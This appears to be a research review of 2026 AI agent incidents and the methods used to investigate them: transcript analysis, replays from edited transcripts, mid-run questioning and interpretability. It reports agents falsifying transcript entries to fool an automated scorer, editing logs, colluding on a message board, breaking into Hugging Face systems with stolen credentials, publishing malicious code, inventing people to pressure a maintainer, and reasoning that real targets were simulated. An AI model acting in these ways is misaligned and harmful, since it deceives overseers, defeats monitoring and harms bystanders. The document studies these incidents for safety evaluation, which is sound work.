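Even the right transcript may be incomplete. The virtual computers that OpenAI's agents used sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's memory. Messages the agent had already posted to the board survived. Two of the 100 messages in the second sample came from an agent that had lost its record of writing them, and its chain of thought mentions seeing messages it did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also ended while the agent was still running.

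After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased an earlier message board. The company's security staff had good reason to act, but the rebuild removed evidence from the weeks before the attack. The outside researchers saw only one transcript from that period and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical step.

False entries are harder to deal with than gaps. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain actions that the agent deliberately falsified. These transcripts show commands that did not run as recorded or results that the agent had planted. For example, one agent issued a command that should have printed a particular word, but it had arranged for a different word to appear in the transcript.

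The agents did this to leave a record of having found the flag in the approved way, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. On 9 July, one agent announced that it could alter its results and shared its method on the board, where other agents tried it and improved it. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified something. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

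The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents had not tried to disguise their chains of thought, and after faking a result, an agent would often write that the fake had worked. Twenty per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or nearer 50 per cent under looser definitions, so far more considered it than are known to have managed it. None appears to have rewritten past entries in the official transcripts by 13 July. Some edited or deleted logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism.

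The figure of 96 is a minimum, because it came from an automated scan that missed several cases the researchers knew about. Skilful tampering would also be the hardest to detect. METR argues that tampering without leaving a trace is far beyond these crude tests, and that it would expect to find some intermediate cases if agents had got that far. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the scan had better tracked what the agents did in the background.

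Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator access to the computers it ran on. The researchers found attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and they thought it unlikely that the copy differed much from the original. They could not confirm this because they had no transcripts from the later attack on OpenAI's systems.

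In the AISI incident, when somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who later looked only at the public page would have got the wrong impression, but AISI could see from the agent's transcript that it had made the edits.

The transcripts in the Hugging Face case gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for the actions in between. The researchers looked for moments when an agent saw the current time, and estimated the other times by assuming that the steps between those moments were evenly spaced. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the actual time.

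Those trials mostly covered stretches where known times were close together. Where known times were sparse, or near the beginning or end of a run, the estimates could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. The broad order of events, from the first message to the credentials to the break-in, is therefore reliable, but claims about which agent did something first are less certain. For instance, at least three agents seem to have falsified results before the one whose method spread, but METR acknowledges that the timestamps may be wrong.

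### Using AI to read the evidence

Transcripts from the Hugging Face incident often ran to many millions of tokens each, the short pieces of text that language models process. Three researchers could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of access to the model, which OpenAI provided for free. The researchers also read many messages and excerpts themselves, but the model had usually chosen the excerpts.

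The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers found and corrected these errors but expect others remain.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The agent had received approval on the message board from other agents taking part in the attack. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the episode, it cited this approval in suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

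Another concern was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was also the model behind some of the attackers. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a different model would have reduced this risk, but not the ordinary errors.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes largely from fixed text-matching rules, which other people can check. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's classification and includes agents that only did supporting work, such as looking for exposed credentials. Findings that something never happened are especially vulnerable. The researchers scanned every transcript for agents that considered warning a human about what was going on. The scan flagged ten cases, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents gave a warning. A person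 can review the flagged cases and discard the false ones, but that review won't reveal any cases the scan missed.

METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also says the work would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

People can also put too much trust in what a model says it believes. On 30 July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after closer study, which included rerunning parts of the incidents. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company says it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make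 such strong claims about what Claude believed. The transcripts were a good record of what Claude wrote and did, and Anthropic's account of those actions did not need the same correction.

### How often, and why

One well-documented run was enough to show that a model can act autonomously and deceptively in the real world without specific prompting, which AISI had never seen so clearly. Estimating how often a model would do this is much harder.

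The AISI figures do not give a reliable rate. Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50 if all the runs had been independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The 19 actions are even less suitable for statistics, because most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

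The Hugging Face numbers have the same problem on a larger scale. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The agents were reading one another's messages, and many gave others' participation as a reason for joining, so their actions are closer to one event than to 533 separate decisions. OpenAI quotes an agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The share of all agents that joined is also unclear, because the published accounts give the number launched only as tens of thousands.

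Dividing Anthropic's seven runs by the 481 million transcripts would give a tiny number with very little meaning. Most of those transcripts probably involved no real target that Claude could have attacked, so they can't show what it would have done with one.

Collecting more cases helps show the range of misconduct but does not by itself solve this problem. METR's largest published collection, of 44 incidents, came out in May 2026 with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the incidents came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests.

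METR rated each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by getting around safeguards or using resources it was not supposed to have. A high overreach score therefore requires a judgement about what the agent knew, and Anthropic later had to revise a judgement of this kind. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence.

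Of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That conclusion is sound for these incidents but is weak evidence about incidents in general, because those in which an agent successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the collection. Within a few months, the agents in the Hugging Face incident were altering their own transcripts, although METR could still recognise the alterations it found.

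The collection can't be used to calculate a rate either. Companies and evaluators look harder in some places than in others, and they choose what to report. Of the 44 reported incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, but nobody knows how many runs those incidents came from.

Records can suggest why an incident happened, but it is easy to read too much into them. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 its models had never solved, although these made up only 22% of the benchmark. This could be because impossible tasks drove agents to cheat, because agents with unsolvable tasks kept running longer and so had more time to find the board and talk about their work, or both. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced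 the behaviour. It says only that this may have played a part in the incident.

In AISI's incident, some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the misconfigured prompts cannot be the whole explanation. The misconfiguration may still have made this behaviour more likely. To find out, AISI would need to compare enough runs with and without the fault, keeping everything else the same and preventing agents from using what others had left behind.

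## Experiments that replay an incident

A transcript records only one course of events, so it can't show what the model would have done with different evidence or instructions. Investigators test this by resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what comes before it, and seeing whether its actions change. They also read the chain of thought, interrupt the run with questions and examine the model's internal activity.

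Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) used all four methods on three of the company's incidents. The most detailed part concerns the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, and much of the exercise was simulated, but by its 30th action Mythos 5 had reached the real internet. It committed to the package plan at about action 67 and published the package more than 1,300 actions later. Along the way, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic wanted to know whether that belief explained the attack.

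### Reading the chain of thought

In 72% of its actions, Mythos 5's reasoning treated the latest tool result as part of the simulation. In 27%, it did not address whether the result was real. Anthropic found only three cases, about 1%, in which the model clearly recognised a sign of the real internet. In one, it noticed that the protection against automated sign-ups seemed real. At the next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real public index would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

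The researchers then showed each tool result by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, at least when asked about it without seeing the rest of the run.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model often skipped. The original model had also been told, falsely, that it had no internet access, which was a fair reason to doubt the first signs of access. But Mythos 5 should have trusted that statement less as contrary evidence built up, and it never tested its surroundings systematically. When real security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

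This method is weak because a model may leave out what drives its behaviour or give reasons that mislead the reader. Anthropic measured the second problem with one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. But hiding the reasoning does not always help. When an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had identified the harm and written about it.

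### Questioning the model partway through

Investigators can also cut off a transcript partway through, insert a question from a human and collect the model's answers. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run, asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

Soon after the model committed to the package plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It recovered to around 30% after the test software replaced the model's working history with a summary for the second time. So for most of the run, the model became less likely to acknowledge possible harm while evidence that the internet was real was growing.

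Some answers also contradicted each other. When Mythos 5 answered that there was a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted that answer and described the environment as certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% when challenged.

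The answers depend heavily on how the researchers word the question. Asking "What's going on?" often produced a different response from asking directly about the internet. Mythos 5 acknowledged harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people, but part of the difference could come from this general sensitivity to wording.

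A question can also make a model consider something it had overlooked. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and in 75% of its answers it said it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it did not. These later answers show that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission. They are poor evidence that it had considered permission during the attack, and its original chain of thought suggests that it had not.

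### Resampling from an edited transcript

For the resampling experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two points, one while it was exploring the available services and one just before it committed to the package plan. The researchers edited the preceding tool result, or inserted a new one, to make the surroundings look more real or more obviously simulated. The model then took five turns, while another Claude model generated the results of its actions.

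At the later point, evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of replays whichever evidence it had seen. At the earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, and the edits again had no significant effect. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

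The researchers also tried a blunter edit, adding a line stating that the server was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line in place, Mythos 5 never tried to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Evidence that the target was real therefore did affect the model's behaviour, but the model seems to have kept going as long as that evidence left room for doubt.

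The researchers also suspected that Mythos 5 was continuing partly because it had already started. They replayed the incident from points close to its harmful actions, inserting a user message that said only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing the model read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% when one turn came between the message and the replay point, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

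The 40% figure is good evidence that a model's own recent actions can outweigh an instruction, but it does not mean that a reminder during a live run would fail 60% of the time. If the three turns after the reminder came from the original run, the edited transcript shows a model reading a clear instruction and ignoring it three times. Mythos 5 would rarely have produced that history itself, since it usually stopped at once.

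Resampling gave a different explanation for Opus 4.7. Its reasoning already described the target as a real company, and adding a registration record for a business several years old made almost no difference to how often it went on to interact with the company's systems (67% of replays, compared with 69% before the edit). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading pages or data. A firm note in the user's turn reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's conduct apparently depended on whether it thought it had permission, and it had hardly tried to check whether it did.

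The replays showed that it was partly luck when the internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, an encouraging event in the original run. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about even odds of stopping within 120 actions. But the decisions may not be independent, because a model that has found a reason to continue may keep using it. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth.

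The same model stopped much more readily when its instructions gave it a legitimate way to do so. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it found that its target had shut down, it stopped within four turns every time.

All these replays start in the middle of a run, after the model has already taken some actions. Some of the misconduct may be a continuation of earlier misconduct, and the experiment cannot show how often the model would have reached that point from a fresh start. The edits and invented tool results may also be unlike anything in the original environment. Comparing edited with unedited replays reduces these problems because both versions share most of them. Anthropic is most confident in these comparisons, partly because they depend less on how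 strictly its automated graders judge each response.

### Reading internal activations

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while the other methods all work with its text and actions. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, and another that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

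Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the translation tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The word-based tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results are consistent with doubts that the model did not write down.

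They are also easy to overinterpret, and the translation tool can produce false descriptions. Anthropic applied it to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), the tool repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But it may only have described the text, since an answer arguing that the environment is simulated builds a justification whether or not the model believes it. Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive by itself. In practice it trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, even though both rely on the model's own account.

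### Why Anthropic withdrew its July explanation

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. If this were the whole explanation, stronger evidence that a target was real should have made an attack less likely. In Mythos 5, such evidence changed the model's statements but had little effect on its actions. The model had also acknowledged possible real-world effects soon after choosing its plan, while it could still abandon it. Opus 4.7 didn't fit the explanation either, because it had called its target real but assumed it was still part of the exercise.

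The July account comes closest to fitting the internal research model. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it stopped in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was real. But its reading of the evidence was lopsided. In its original reasoning, the model classed 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them individually classed 66% that way.

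Anthropic has revised its July explanation and now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. It does not claim that Mythos 5 knowingly lied in its reasoning. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The experiments make a sincere, well-founded mistake unlikely, but self-deception is harder to distinguish from concealment.

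### AISI's replication

In October 2026, AISI published experiments on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 used invented people to press a volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) uses compaction, a routine feature of long runs. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

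For each model, the researchers ran 25 replays at each even number of additions from 0 to 16, making 225 in all. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5's answers usually stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, so some of these replays may have ended before the model attempted anything harmful. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally come from the developer or user,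 not from a summary of earlier work.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. Of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in the main comparison, six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, there was a clear gap between answers and actions only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. In the replays where models attacked, they wrote about possible harm between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. In many attacks, the model may therefore not have considered harm at all while working, and made that judgement only when the researchers' question prompted it.

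Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and identified 15 types of argument they considered plainly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the fact that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

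Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. It is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was real were more likely to look sound to the people drawing up the list. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the models also make invalid arguments that a maintainer is real. The replays are stronger evidence of motivated reasoning, because Mythos 5 continued even when the summary left little doubt. It also said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the replays went on, much as it had become less willing to acknowledge harm in Anthropic's study.

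Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a parallel study published on the same day, analyses the attack on the maintainer in depth and also covers the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of invented people "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the malicious package, though somewhat closer to the assigned task because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first. Describing both studies, XenoSpectrum also reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This persistence resembles the momentum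 effect in Anthropic's September experiments.

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models they compared and that newer models did much better. Their agreement is useful, but it is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations. Although AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, the teams shared and discussed their findings while they worked. AISI also used Claude Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify the results, so any blind spot in that model could affect AISI's figures too. METR will carry out a further review.

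### How newer models behaved

The quickest way to compare models is to have a new model continue the transcript of an old incident. Anthropic did this from the point where Mythos 5 chose its plan. Mythos 5 itself declined to proceed in about 23% of replays, its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But when Opus 5 continued the internal research model's transcript, it almost never declined. These replays lasted a single turn and gave each new model a history of another model's misconduct, so they are a poor guide to how the new model would act if it did the task from the start.

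Anthropic and AISI therefore also built complete simulations. Anthropic's scenarios were hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into someone else's system or deceiving a person. AISI created 100 varied scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at the task, and recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Four models appear in both sets of results.

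| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic's scenarios | Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI's scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

The large differences between the columns show that a single percentage means little without a description of the test that produced it. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, and its automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

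Mythos 5 stands out in both columns, but the results do not show steady improvement from one generation to the next. In Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did clearly better than Mythos 5, but they took severely harmful actions more often than the older Claude Opus 4.6 (21% of runs) and Opus 4.7 (22%).

AISI's results for OpenAI's models went in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported a similar increase in September, based on tests of Astra before its public release. The lack of attempts by GPT-5.5 isn't necessarily a sign of restraint. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not go through with an attack, they mainly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly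 wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

### Better training or recognising the test

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training matters. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without these exercises because staff found it more usable and its test results were only slightly worse. The company now considers that decision a mistake.

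In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of these exercises. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was about 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the wider set. Because the two finished models shared the first part of their training, comparing them gives better evidence for an effect of training than comparing model generations does.

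AISI does not rule out that better training made the newer Claude models behave well, but it cannot separate this from the effect of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of the runs AISI analysed. The newer models' reasoning did so much more often, and they may have behaved well because they recognised the test's purpose. Anthropic's training experiment doesn't settle this, since extra exercises about limits could also have made the model better at spotting a test of its limits.

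Another measure suggests that awareness of being tested has continued to grow. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic judged that this awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card and points out that the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

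If a model recognises that a scenario is artificial, this could bias the results in either direction. The model may behave unusually well if it realises its conduct is being tested, but it may attack more freely if it realises its target is fake, because it expects no real harm. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking scenarios, the model believed that something was fake. In about three-quarters of these runs by Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

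A model that believes it is in a simulation is correct when it is in a replica, so an attack there is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. The problem is worst for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated. AISI therefore left Astra out of its main analysis of the replayed incident. But models also make such statements when they are wrong, as Mythos 5 did in July, and AISI advises evaluators not to dismiss misconduct just because a model called its surroundings simulated.

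To separate the effects of training from those of recognising a test, investigators would have to keep the model the same and change only how likely it is to recognise the test. For instance, they could repeat a replication after removing cues that reveal it is a test. If a newer model then attacked more often, recognition would explain at least part of its apparent improvement.

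## How much proof a finding needs

The records of an incident, even with replays, may answer one question about a model but not another. For example, a complete transcript can prove that an agent attacked a stranger's project but show almost nothing about how often it would do so again. Assessors therefore need a standard of evidence, which is how strong the evidence must be before they base a given claim or decision on it. For behaviour that nobody planned to test, the right standard depends on what the assessor wants to claim.

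### Five claims about one incident

A sentence such as "the model recklessly attacked an outsider" combines several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Best evidence for it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct occurred | Transcripts, computer logs and confirmation from the people affected | Missing or altered records |
| It crossed a line that applied | The instructions and rules in force during the run | A vague scope, or a rule written afterwards |
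| The model was responsible, not the set-up | Other models in the same set-up, or the same model in a corrected one | Several conditions changing at once |
| It would recur at some rate | Many independent runs under stated conditions | Runs that affect one another, or conditions unlike real use |
| It had a particular motive | Experiments that change what the model stands to gain | Reliance on the model's own account |

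The easiest claim to prove is usually that the conduct occurred, especially if somebody outside the investigation confirms it. In the AISI incident, the agent proposed its malicious code on GitHub, a public platform for sharing software, and AISI reports that GitHub confirmed violations of its terms of service. This evidence makes it hard to sustain the suspicion, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reported among some commentators, that the 2026 incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, at least for this incident.

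An investigation can establish what an AI system did without establishing much else. In the Hugging Face case, METR agreed with OpenAI not to cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR's report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it was not meant to establish how often such behaviour occurs or its root cause.

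The model and the set-up usually share responsibility. AISI's agents could not have reached a stranger without open internet access, but access alone did not make them invent people and lie. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on separate tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, which suggests that the model contributed. The company searched the model's training for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. Assessors can still ask whether a model that behaved as its developer intended would have done the same in that set-up. If it would not, the model has a fault, even if the evaluator was also careless.

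Motive is the hardest of the five to establish. METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack on Hugging Face during the peak hour for joining. Each agent could have more than one label. The model labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking task solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%.

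METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Agents often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them. The labels therefore summarise, at best, the reasons that agents wrote down. An investigator could test whether those reasons drove the attack by giving new agents the scorer's code at the start and seeing whether they still tried to break in.

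Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 attacked when it resumed the task, even though it acknowledged in answers to separate questions that an attack would harm a real person. Its actions are the better guide to what it would do next time, but its answers are better evidence that it could recognise the harm, because an agent that never considers whether it will harm someone shows no sign of that ability in its actions. An incident can similarly conflict with a good score on a formal safety test. One verified attack disproves the claim that a model never attacks outsiders, but the model may still have a low average attack rate across the situations the testers chose.

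### Choosing a rule after the event

If there is no scoring rule from a test, assessors can judge conduct by the task's stated scope, the developer's published rules for its models, or ordinary prohibitions on harm, such as deceiving people or breaking into their computers.

A clear scope is the most specific of these standards. OpenAI's instructions to the ExploitGym agents limited them to one intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents evidently understood this limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent called the attack malicious and decided not to take part.

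AISI's agents had less guidance. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, nobody had "explicitly told" them what was forbidden online. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The exercise had a list of out-of-scope targets, but such a list cannot include everyone on the internet. In a few of its later answers, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's absence from the list as a sign that he or she was part of the exercise.

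The finding against the Hugging Face agents can therefore rest on disobedience, but the finding against AISI's agents must rest mostly on a rule that applied even though nobody had stated it. There is some evidence that Mythos 5 knew such a rule. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it argued in 17% of its answers that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must have been planted. The argument is circular, but it assumes that attacking a real bystander would be wrong. The model gave these answers afterwards, so they do not establish that it had this premise in mind during the attack.

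Developers' published rules can fill some of the gaps in a task's instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, and by default gives no authority to text a model encounters through its tools. METR notes that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. That may help explain why they obeyed one another, but under the Model Spec a request from the board could not authorise a break-in. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should be careful about concluding that a situation is unreal when it meets an obstacle in its work. Mythos 5's conduct in July was close to what that passage warns against.

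These documents are limited as standards for judging behaviour because they are broad statements of intent, each company can revise its own, and the same act might break one company's rules but not another's. It is also unclear how far a company's public rules cover an experimental model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it did not intend for production.

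Ordinary prohibitions hold whichever company made the model, and agents can apply them unprompted. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent with access to somebody's email credentials considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person into helping with an intrusion) and asked the other agents to approve or veto the plan. METR reports that ethical concerns stopped it. By then, hundreds of the same agents were willing to break into a company's servers, so the agents did not respect every prohibition even though they could recognise this one.

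Ordinary prohibitions are less useful for judging less serious cases, because people disagree about them. Almost anyone would condemn inventing people to put pressure on a volunteer, but reusing another agent's abandoned account is harder to judge if nobody has forbidden it. A platform's terms of service can help, because they existed before the run and the platform, not the assessor, decides whether somebody has broken them. But they forbid trivial acts as well as dangerous ones, so a violation does not show that the conduct was serious.

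An assessor should at least state which rule the finding depends on and whether it was in force at the time. Reports on AI models often leave out such assumptions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside groups. Of these, 18 gave some justification for their methods and 18 acknowledged limitations, but only 12 addressed their assumptions, such as what the evaluators regarded as good performance.

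### From nine runs in 43 to a rate

Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of AISI's test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). Small samples vary a lot by luck, so statisticians report a range along with the percentage. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

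(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Mythos 5, this gives a midpoint of 23.3% and a margin of 11.9 points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it runs from about 0.5% to 15%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would put Sol's lower limit at about −3%, which is impossible.

These intervals are misleading, even though they look cautious. The formula assumes that each run is independent, like a coin toss, but some of AISI's agents used what an earlier agent had left behind. AISI says that the 19 actions it recorded "were not separate incidents".

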